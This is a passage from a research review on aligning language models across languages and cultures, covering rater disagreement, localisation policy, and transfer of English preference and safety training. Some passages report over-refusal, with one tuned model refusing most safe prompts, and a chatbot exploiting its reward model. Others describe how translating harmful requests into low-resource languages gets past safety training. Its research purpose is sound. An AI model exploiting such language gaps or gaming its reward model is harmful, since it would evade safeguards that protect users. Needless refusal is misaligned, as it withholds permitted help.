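This number overstates how much countries differ on any single question. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to each of 41 unrelated questions. Guessing a person's country by whether they mostly answered yes or no would be right about 90% of the time. Yet on any one question, two people from the same country would disagree 48% of the time, and two people from different countries 52%. A rater judges one pair of answers at a time, so national differences that are obvious across a whole survey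 could be hard to see in preference data.

Agarwal and colleagues turned the survey answers into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries and tuned models on them. They then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which answers were more typical of their country, not which ones they preferred themselves. These evaluators found the tuned models' answers more representative of their country's values.

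The best direct evidence is the survey of 15,000 people behind Community Alignment, because participants in all five countries chose between professional translations of the same answers. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences in every country centred roughly on the balanced answers, with large minorities on each side of both value scales. The models' own answers leaned less towards secular values and self-expression in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models' answers were more traditional in Hindi.

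Smaller studies also find modest national preferences and a lot of disagreement within countries. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people read story summaries in their own language and chose between two morals. They slightly preferred morals by writers from their own region to those by writers from elsewhere, but preferred morals by language models to both. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three annotators per country compared answers meant for children, and they disagreed enough that the paper rejects the idea of a single correct standard for each culture. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants judged situations set in various countries and agreed least about those set in their own.

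That last result suggests that hiring a few raters in each country may not close the gap. Outsiders may agree about Brazil because they share a stereotype of it, while Brazilians know how much opinions vary. Three Brazilian raters would know things that American raters don't, but they would be too few to establish what Brazilians want.

### Local norms against the developer's rules

Suppose a gay teenager asks a chatbot for advice in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. A chatbot that followed the majority's norms might tell him to change, which its developer's rules could forbid. People disagree about whether the chatbot should follow the majority's norms or the developer's rules.

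OpenAI's policy is to adapt to local norms, within limits. The company's *Our approach to localization* argues that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", and reports that governments want more than a translated system. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, the *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for model behaviour, lets localisation change only "guideline"-level rules, which are defaults. Localisation may override higher-level rules only to comply with the law.

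The main argument for such limits is that they protect people who are in the minority where they live, like the teenager. A country's norms are also hard to define when its people disagree about them, and a government that asks for a localised chatbot may not speak for its citizens. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that the company changed some rules where they did not. OpenAI says the participants ranked four answers to each prompt and came from 19 countries. That is only about 50 people per country on average, so broad agreement overall could hide strong objections in a few places.

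One argument for following local norms is that the developer's rules are not neutral either. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue that models often apply the norms of English-speaking countries even when they write in other languages, and that developers should make cultural competence a design goal from the start. On this view, a company that holds every country to one standard is exporting its own culture, and a few American firms have no special authority to decide how families elsewhere should treat their elders. Agarwal and colleagues add that Western-centred models can make people's writing, and the values in it, more alike.

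Even experts in the same profession disagree about how far answers should vary. In a survey of medical professionals reported in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany said a model's answers should adapt rather than stay the same across languages. When the researchers told language models to play these professionals, the models mostly chose consistency, whatever country they were given, so a company couldn't settle the question by polling simulated doctors.

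Many supposed conflicts disappear when local knowledge is separated from local exceptions. A chatbot needs information about the stereotype of the Hakka to apply an ordinary rule against ethnic insults, but the rule doesn't have to change. Local raters are therefore valuable even to a developer who wants the same rules everywhere. The real dispute is about exceptions. Under OpenAI's policy, a government can get an exception to the main rules by passing a law, but a widespread custom can't override them. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially where they could affect human rights. Users would then know about an exception, but that wouldn't help the teenager if the law required the chatbot to turn him away.

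## Whether training on English preferences carries over

A chatbot may be less safe or less helpful in Hausa than in English because its developers trained it on no ratings of Hausa answers, or because it saw so little Hausa in pretraining that such ratings wouldn't help. Researchers usually get their Hausa text from translation software, so bad translations can look like either problem in an experiment.

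These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is missing preference data, English-only training should leave other languages behind even when the model knows them well, and adding comparisons in those languages should fix the problem. If the cause is too little pretraining text, English-only training should carry over to languages the model knows well, and even thousands of Hausa comparisons should barely improve its Hausa answers. If the cause is bad translation, comparisons by Hausa speakers should work even though machine-translated ones don't. More than one explanation can be true, and languages with little pretraining text also tend to be translated badly, because translation software learns from text too.

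### The case for blaming pretraining

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. They used NLLB, Meta's translation model, to translate harmful English requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. They also used GPT-4 to classify each answer as harmful, a refusal or irrelevant (for example, one that just repeated the request).

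They report harmful answers to about 35% of the requests in low-resource languages and 1% in high-resource ones. In their results table, the average for low-resource languages is slightly lower, at 30%, with rates ranging from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. These percentages exclude irrelevant answers, which made up about a quarter of the total in low-resource languages. As a share of all requests, the harmful-response rate in those languages was about 22%, still far higher than in Chinese or Spanish.

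To find the cause, Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 themselves. They translated Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into four high-resource languages besides English (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They used the translations first for SFT, then to train a reward model, and finally for preference tuning. The average harmful-response rates, again without irrelevant answers, were:

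| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT on all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| SFT, then preference tuning, on all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Preference tuning on English only | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's own version) | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Overall, training on ten languages lowered the harmful-response rate from 77.4% to 66.0% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 78.0% in low-resource ones. The rate went back up in both groups when preference tuning was applied to the SFT model, so preference tuning did not produce either improvement.

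The reward model was probably part of the reason. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about the same as chance. If a reward model scores Hausa answers at random, training on those scores is unlikely to make a chatbot safer in Hausa.

Shen and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 was pretrained on too little text in low-resource languages to benefit from later training, because the other obvious causes didn't seem to fit. The untuned model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, so the gap appeared during the later training. But that training used the same examples in every language, which seems to rule out a shortage of low-resource examples at that stage. They also trained a version only on Kamba, a language of Kenya, and its harmful-response rate in Kamba rose from 74% to 78%.

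Their one direct test of this idea gives it little support. They repeated the SFT with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful-response rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource languages. Both drops were 2.4 points, but if a shortage of low-resource text explained the gap between the two groups, the drop should have been larger in the low-resource group.

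In their 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that several studies identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck for safety in low-resource languages. The review includes Shen and colleagues' study, so it is not entirely independent support.

### How bad translation could produce the same result

Shen and colleagues used a fairly small version of NLLB, with 1.3 billion parameters, to translate the training data, the test requests and the answers. Suppose one English answer declines to explain how to break into a house, and the other gives instructions. If NLLB turns both into muddled Hausa, the label still marks one as better, but nothing in the text shows why. Even a fluent Hausa speaker would do little better than chance on such pairs, so bad translations could explain the reward model's 49.4% as well as thin pretraining could.

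Bad translation would also explain why training on Kamba failed to help Kamba. Every language had the same number of examples, but their quality probably differed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise to their evaluation, and they couldn't afford a thorough check by people. *CAPO* (2025), a study of preference tuning in several languages, raises the related concern that translated comparisons often keep the artefacts and biases of the source language and may not reflect what people prefer.

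The results are even harder to interpret because the published rates of harmful answers are calculated only from relevant ones. Llama 2 Chat gave relevant answers to about 91% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 37% in low-resource ones. The published rate is higher in low-resource languages, but as a share of all requests, harmful answers come to about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. Speakers of low-resource languages were less likely to get a harmful answer because the model so often produced nonsense.

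The English-only version avoids the problem of translated training data, but its training still carried over poorly to other languages. Preference tuning on English lowered the harmful-response rate in English from 86% to 60%. In Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, the average fell only from 75% to 70%. These are high-resource languages that translation software handles well, so the result fits the idea that a model needs preference data in each language. But Llama 2 was pretrained mostly on English text, and even its French may have been too weak for much transfer.

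### Toxicity falls in 17 languages after English training

A study from the same year had much more success using English-only training to reduce toxicity. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tuned six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair contained a preferred, non-toxic continuation of a prompt and a rejected, toxic one.

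They then gave the models about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic tool, Perspective API, scored them. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages:

| Model | Before | After English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|
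| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained under 2% of those models' parameters but all the parameters of the two small ones. The tuned models also wrote less fluently, and the larger ones became more repetitive.

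The researchers found 36 of mGPT's roughly 197,000 neurons that were active on toxic prompts and made toxic words more likely in several languages. When they manually reduced these neurons' activity, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English-only tuning had also reduced the activity of these neurons. This is good evidence that English training can carry over by changing parts of the model that many languages share.

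Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in its pretraining. It tended to fall more in languages where mGPT's internal representations better matched sentences with their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). Both findings fit the pretraining explanation. But none of the 17 languages is low-resource, because Perspective API doesn't cover such languages, so the study can't show what happens in Hausa or Igbo.

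### Using one language's reward model in another

A reward model trained on English comparisons can rank answers in other languages. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Reuse Your Rewards*. For summarisation, they trained reward models on human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For open-ended chat, they used OpenAssistant's rankings in English, Spanish and Russian. They then used each reward model to improve a model's answers in the other languages.

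Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and some from best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. An LLM judge or a human rater then compared the resulting answers with those from the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Human raters preferred the improved answers in up to 70% of comparisons or slightly more, depending on the pair of languages. English was most often the best source language.

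The win rate for summaries chosen by best-of-n selection averaged 58.8% over all 30 pairs of different languages. When Wu and colleagues instead translated the ratings data and trained a new reward model in the target language, the average was 57.5%. Reusing the original reward model therefore worked at least as well as translating its data, and it is much cheaper for a developer who wants to add many languages.

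A reward model trained on human ratings in another language sometimes even beat one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favour particular words in its training language, and that a chatbot writing in that language can get high scores just by using them. Favouring certain English words would do little to raise the scores of a chatbot writing in Spanish. The evidence for this is thin, though, because word counts explained almost as much of the variation in scores when reward models judged another language (63%) as when they judged their own (65%).

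Reward models trained only on English also did well in a more direct comparison. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs, and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On a translated version of RewardBench, the English-trained models were more accurate overall in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

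The main weakness of this comparison is that the target-language data was machine-translated. It shows that original English preference data can work better than translated data, but Korean speakers' own judgments might have worked better than both. Wu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because their ratings came from people who had read the original text in each language.

The averages also don't show a large exception for ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English-trained reward models were 11 to 14 points less accurate than the ones trained on Chinese translations. The English-trained models made up for this on reasoning items, where they were 17 to 27 points more accurate. Many of those items contain code, which translation software can easily damage.

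Hong and colleagues then tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the reward models' choices. According to an LLM judge, English-trained reward models improved the chatbot in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. They did at least as well as the target-language reward models in every language, with a tie in Chinese. The chatbot improved in Chinese even though the English-trained reward models were worse at judging Chinese chat.

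Developers can also do without a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes how to use the implicit reward of a chatbot tuned on English to rank answers in other languages. Average win rates rose by 12.7%, or by 6.0% after correcting for answer length, so about half of the apparent gain may have come from longer answers.

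### CroCo and the argument from ranking

Reward models often give higher scores in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues argue in *CroCo* that this needn't stop a single reward model from working in every language, as long as it ranks the answers within each language correctly.

In their method, the chatbot writes 64 answers to each prompt in one language, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean, so it is clearly worse than the chosen answer but usually not the worst of the 64.

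Suppose the reward model's scores in a language follow

R = a × q + b

where q is an answer's quality, and a (which is positive) and b are constants for that language. The answer with the highest R is also the one with the highest q. The mean of the scores is a × μ_q + b and their standard deviation is a × σ_q, where μ_q and σ_q are the mean and standard deviation of quality. An answer's distance from the target for rejection is therefore

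|R − (μ − 2σ)| = a × |q − (μ_q − 2σ_q)|

The constant b no longer appears, and a multiplies every distance equally, so the method rejects the same answer whatever the values of a and b. DPO then uses only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. But if the reward model ranked the answers wrongly, the training pairs would be wrong too.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues tuned two chatbots, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya, in English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The reward model was the English-trained Skywork-Reward-V2, built on a multilingual model, Qwen3-8B. In one version, they tuned a separate copy of each chatbot for each language. In the other, they pooled all seven languages and allowed the chosen and rejected answers to be in different languages. Only the separate version is a clean test of the argument, because pairs that mix languages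 require scores that are comparable across languages.

The gains on standard language and knowledge tests were modest. With separate tuning, EuroLLM improved in five of the seven languages, from 0.2 points in Dutch to 3.6 in Italian, and got worse in English and Spanish. Tiny Aya changed by no more than 0.4 points in any language. Zhang and colleagues write that Tiny Aya improved in 11 of 14 cases across both versions of the experiment, but their results table shows improvement in only 7.

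Open-ended answers improved more clearly. In the pooled version, with one LLM as judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58%, and the tuned Tiny Aya did the same with win rates of 56% to 66%. With a second LLM as judge, the tuned EuroLLM still won in all seven by smaller margins, but the original Tiny Aya won in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the researchers tuned it separately for each. No human raters checked these results.

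The experiments therefore support the argument in the case of European languages written in the Latin alphabet. They don't test it for languages such as Hausa or Amharic, where the reward model may rank answers wrongly. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the reward model ranked the chatbots' answers in each language. Its high score on M-RewardBench doesn't show that it is accurate in low-resource languages, because the benchmark includes hardly any of them. If a reward model is right only half the time, as Shen and colleagues' was in low-resource languages, half of the pairs will have the worse answer marked as better, however comparable the scores are.

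Another *CroCo* experiment tests more directly whether English is enough. Zhang and colleagues tuned EuroLLM on English prompts and answers alone, then compared the results with tuning in each target language. Target-language tuning did better in four of six languages, by less than half a point in German, French and Dutch and by 4.3 points in Italian, though the Italian result rests on only three test datasets. English-only tuning did better in Danish and Spanish. Except in Italian, the choice of tuning language made little difference.

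### Why the results differ between languages

These studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different languages. English preferences carried over well to European languages, and to some extent to Chinese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. The clearest failures were in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Irish, Maltese and Welsh also have little text available, but they use the Latin alphabet, and the model that improved in these languages was built for European ones.

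One possible reason for the pattern is that models partly work in English when they write in other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of four large models into words. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, its layers decoded to the English words "water" and "lake" before it produced *eau* and *lac*. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of the words in Gemma 2 and 41% in Aya 23, which had the most multilingual pretraining of the four. If a model represents an insult in nearly the same way in every language, training it to avoid insults in English should also affect its use of them in other languages. This is an inference, since Schut and colleagues did no preference tuning.

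In African languages, the connection to English safety training looks much weaker. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured it in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and safe English prompts and called it the refusal direction, r_en. They computed the same difference for each African language, r_lang, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

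retained share = 100% × (r_lang · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

At a share of 100%, harmful prompts would move the model as far in the refusal direction as they do in English. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10%, and often negative, for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

Native speakers corrected the translations of these prompts, so bad translation is a much less likely explanation than it was for Shen and colleagues' results. Replacing literal translations with versions adapted to local culture also made little difference to the retained share. But Oppong and colleagues studied models' internal states rather than their answers, so a model could refuse a Hausa request in a way that their measure misses.

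Developers may still be able to repair such a weak connection without new safety data in every language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training carried over to languages missing from the safety data when the researchers concentrated it on the parts of a model that several languages share. If so, pretraining had already connected those languages to some extent.

### Why the results differ between tasks

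Differences between languages can't fully explain why the results vary, because two of the studies got very different results from the same model, Llama 2. In one, English-only tuning cut the toxicity rate from 55.5% to 21.4% across 17 languages. In the other, by Shen and colleagues, it lowered the harmful-response rate in four widely used languages only from 75% to 70%.

Refusing is probably harder to transfer than avoiding toxic language. A model can become less toxic mainly by making certain words and topics less likely, but to refuse, it has to recognise what the user is trying to do and respond quite differently. The two studies also used different training data and measures, so this explanation is an inference.

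Open chat seems to fall in between. Much of what makes an answer good, such as staying on the subject, is the same in any language, and reward models trained on English can score it. They are less suited to scoring tone or fit with local customs, and Wu and colleagues expect less transfer for culture-specific tasks. The poor results for Chinese chat in Hong and colleagues' study may be an example, though chat accuracy didn't suffer in Spanish, Italian or Korean.

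Transfer can also be measured on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so that scoring doesn't depend on raters, reward models or translated answers. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine models on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles. English-only training raised average scores by 25.9 points in English, 22.7 in Spanish and 17.3 in Swahili. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points.

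Training on English therefore improved performance on Swahili questions about half as much as training on Swahili did. The large gain from Swahili training also suggests that models can still improve in a low-resource language after pretraining. However, Dobler and colleagues rewarded the models for reasoning in English, so a model had to understand the Swahili question but could do most of its reasoning in its strongest language, which is less demanding than writing a good answer in Swahili.

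### How much a model already knows

Most of the successful experiments started with models that were already good at the languages in question. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used chatbots that had been through post-training, probably in several languages, before they were trained on English preferences. Their results show that adding English preference training can help such a model, but not that a model with only English post-training would do as well. Ryan and colleagues' study of Tülu suggests that even a little non-English SFT data may matter.

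Preference data in a language still seems useful when a model has been pretrained well in that language. *SambaLingo* (2024) adapted models to Hungarian and Arabic, then tuned them with different mixtures of English and target-language preferences. The Hungarian model did only slightly worse with ten times as much English as Hungarian data, winning 45% of comparisons against one tuned on equal amounts. The Arabic model did much worse at the same ratio, winning 35%. The equal mixture also contained more data in total, which could account for some of its advantage.

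It seems most likely that pretraining limits how much English preferences can help, and that preference data in the language itself matter most for whatever doesn't transfer, such as refusals and local style. Using only English preference data probably does only modest harm to general helpfulness in Spanish or German. For Hausa or Igbo, too little pretraining text is probably the bigger problem, though Shen and colleagues state this more firmly than their evidence supports. The limit for today's leading models is also unclear, because most of the chatbots that these researchers tuned had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models may know Hausa well enough for English preferences to carry over.

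To separate the effects of pretraining and preference data, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could train one copy of a model on extra Hausa text and leave another unchanged, then tune each copy separately on English comparisons, machine-translated comparisons and comparisons made by Hausa speakers. If only the speakers' comparisons helped the unchanged copy, the problem would be translation.

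## Adding preference data in more languages

If English preferences carry over only partly to other languages, the obvious fix is to train on comparisons in those languages too. Developers can collect comparisons from native speakers, translate them from English or generate them with language models, and some newer methods are designed to work with about a hundred per language. Most of these approaches have helped somewhat, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models and have mainly used other models to grade the results.

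### Native and translated comparisons

Native speakers who judge answers in their own language give the most direct signal. HelpSteer3-Preference and Community Alignment show that a large company can hire enough of them for widely spoken languages. Researchers have less evidence on how much these judgments improve a chatbot compared with cheaper data, because they have mostly tuned multilingual chatbots on translated or synthetic comparisons.

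Translation is the cheapest way to add a language. In 2023, researchers on the Okapi project used it for 26 languages. They translated English instructions, had a model answer them, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) report in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that later multilingual models outperformed Okapi's without any preference tuning. They suspect that bad translations were the cause, but the later models may also have been better to begin with.

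### Synthetic comparisons in 23 languages

Dang and colleagues wanted comparisons that would steer a model away from the stilted wording of translations. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and used NLLB to translate them into 22 other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. The 23 languages cover about half the world's population, but none comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

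Two of Cohere's models then answered each prompt. Command, which works best in English, answered in English, and the researchers translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model picked the better answer, and in 91% of cases it rejected the translated one. A model trained on these labels therefore mostly learns to prefer direct answers by Command R+ to translated answers by Command. The labels contain less information about what makes one fluent Turkish answer more helpful than another.

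They tuned Aya 23 8B, a chatbot that Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned in all 23 languages but had not preference-tuned. One method, DPO, learns from the fixed pairs. The other, RLOO, is an online method in which the reward model scores new answers that the chatbot writes during training, as with InstructGPT. RLOO needs only the prompts from the dataset, so adding a language this way requires translated prompts and a reward model that can score answers in that language.

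GPT-4 Turbo compared the tuned chatbot's answers with the original's on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% is still an improvement if the loss rate is lower. These are the averages over all 23 languages:

| Training data | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only (50,000 prompts) | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
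| Five languages (10,000 each) | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages (about 2,200 each) | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 23 languages (10,000 each) | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

With the total fixed at 50,000 prompts, replacing English-only data with data in 23 languages improved both DPO and RLOO, and RLOO did better on every mixture. With RLOO, five languages worked about as well as 23, and adding 180,000 prompts didn't improve results further. The largest RLOO run started to get worse halfway through its first pass over the data, perhaps because the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In a separate test of summaries, though, 23 languages beat five, by 70.7% to 65.1%.

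The five-language mixture contained English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the 18 languages it left out, the RLOO model won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%. The model trained only on English won 46.3% and lost 39.3% in the languages its training left out. The published averages imply a win rate of about 52.6% in the five training languages, so the other 18 gained at least as much. Training on several languages seems to help a model learn preferences that apply to all of them. But Aya 23 had already learned those 18 languages in pretraining and SFT, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in Hausa.

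Replacing most of the English prompts with prompts in other languages did not clearly make answers in English worse. The win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5% with DPO but rose from 47.5% to 53.0% with RLOO. With only 200 English test prompts, these changes amount to 15 and 11 answers, so chance could explain much of them.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, with no human raters. The reward model used in training agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time, so training favored answers the judge was likely to prefer. When Meta's researchers checked a similar result with human raters for MENLO, the gain those raters found was less than half of the judge's estimate. The test prompts also excluded anything tied to a particular culture or place, where comparisons by native speakers would probably help most.

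Besides labelling, synthetic data also require computing power and permission to train on a model's output. A single training run for a model with only 8 billion parameters could take five days on eight H100 GPUs. Cohere's terms of use forbid training on its models' output, so Dang and colleagues needed a special exception. A university group using the same method with a commercial model might not get one.

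### Teaching refusals in several languages

Refusals seem to transfer from English less well than general helpfulness does, so one would expect multilingual data to help most with safety. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this in 12 European languages. The researchers started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had modified to remove refusals. Language models generated the harmful requests, the refusals and the harmful answers. The researchers then used DPO to train the Llama models to prefer the refusals.

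Two safety classifiers judged the results, with GPT-4o-mini deciding when they disagreed. These are the harmful-response rates, as shares of 1,400 harmful requests per language. The low-resource group, by the study's definition, is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
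| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. In Slovenian, for example, the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests after English-only training and to 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. But the 12-language dataset was 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

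The smaller model, by contrast, was safer on average after English-only training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the 12-language data worked best for both models, but their table shows that the smaller one gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time after training on that data and 2.5% after training on English alone. They also made a fairer comparison by training it on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. In seven of the 11 other languages, English pairs prevented more harmful answers than pairs in the language itself. Even in Latvian, the rate of harmful answers was 6.2% after training on English pairs and 8.1% after training on Latvian ones.

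English-only training caused a different problem in the smaller model, which often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but it may be useless to a Slovak speaker who doesn't know why the chatbot refused.

Training a model on a dataset in which the right answer is always a refusal can also make it refuse too often. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) cites an earlier method of generating multilingual safety data that made a model reject more harmless prompts. A study of Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, shows how this happens and how to avoid it.

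For that study, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages. They used real posts from a Singaporean forum and local Reddit pages, and inserted them into templates to make prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the unsafe prompts with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms. Each version of the model trained on 25,000 examples. The test had 12,500 unsafe prompts and 12,500 safe ones:

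| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

DPO needs two answers to each prompt, and only the unsafe prompts had two. The DPO training data therefore included no prompts for which refusing was wrong, and the trained model refused 69.4% of safe prompts. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single answers labelled good or bad, so Lim and colleagues could include safe prompts. When they left the safe prompts out, KTO after SFT also refused 30.6% of safe prompts, which suggests that the missing data did more harm than the choice of algorithm. Single labels are also easier to collect than pairs, which helps in a language with few raters.

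Lim and colleagues say in their abstract that they cut toxicity by 99%, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a cut of 83%. The 8.7% may be too high. If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, at least 8.3% of its answers counted as both refusals and toxic, possibly because the toxicity detector reacted to offensive words that the refusals repeated. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no preference comparisons. General ability fell only slightly, with benchmark scores about 3% lower on average.

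### Borrowing the reward gap from English

Translated safety data are often noisy, and a method called MPO reduces the damage by taking part of the training signal from English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, begin by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in language t:

RGₜ = (1/|y_safe|) log π(y_safe | x) − (1/|y_unsafe|) log π(y_unsafe | x)

RG stands for reward gap, x is the request, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and π is the probability the model gives to that answer. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The typical token of a safe answer was therefore nearly five times as probable as that of an unsafe answer in English, but only about 5% more probable in Swahili.

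MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language closer to the gap in the dominant language, usually English:

loss = average of (β × RG_target − RG_dominant)² + average of ‖h − h_original‖²

Here β is a scaling factor, and RG_dominant comes from the model before training. The second term penalises changes to h, the model's internal representation of prompts in the dominant language, to preserve its abilities in that language.

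Suppose the gap for one pair is 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, and β is 1. The first term is then 2.25 and falls to 0.16 once the Swahili gap reaches 1.2. DPO would keep rewarding a wider gap, no matter how noisy the translation is. MPO stops rewarding a wider gap once the Swahili gap matches the English one, so if the model barely distinguishes the two answers in English, MPO doesn't push hard for a gap in Swahili either.

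Zhao, Hu and colleagues translated 100 English safety pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700 pairs including the originals. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that people had translated, these were the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
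| DPO | 6.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

An attack counts as successful unless the model gives a meaningful refusal, so the success rates include both harmful and irrelevant answers. Some of the gain in Swahili could come from fewer irrelevant answers. Gemma 2 9B started out safer and improved less. Its average attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%, compared with 10.6% under DPO.

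MPO also worked well with translations from all three sizes of NLLB the researchers tried, including a model half the size of the one Shen and colleagues had used in their less successful experiments. It depends much more on a good reference language than on the size of the translation model. When the researchers replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, the average attack success rate rose to 58.2%, far higher than with no training.

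Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and conversation changed little or improved. These tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, so they would detect little over-refusal. It is also unclear whether MPO would help models much larger than the three the researchers tuned, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### A hundred comparisons per language

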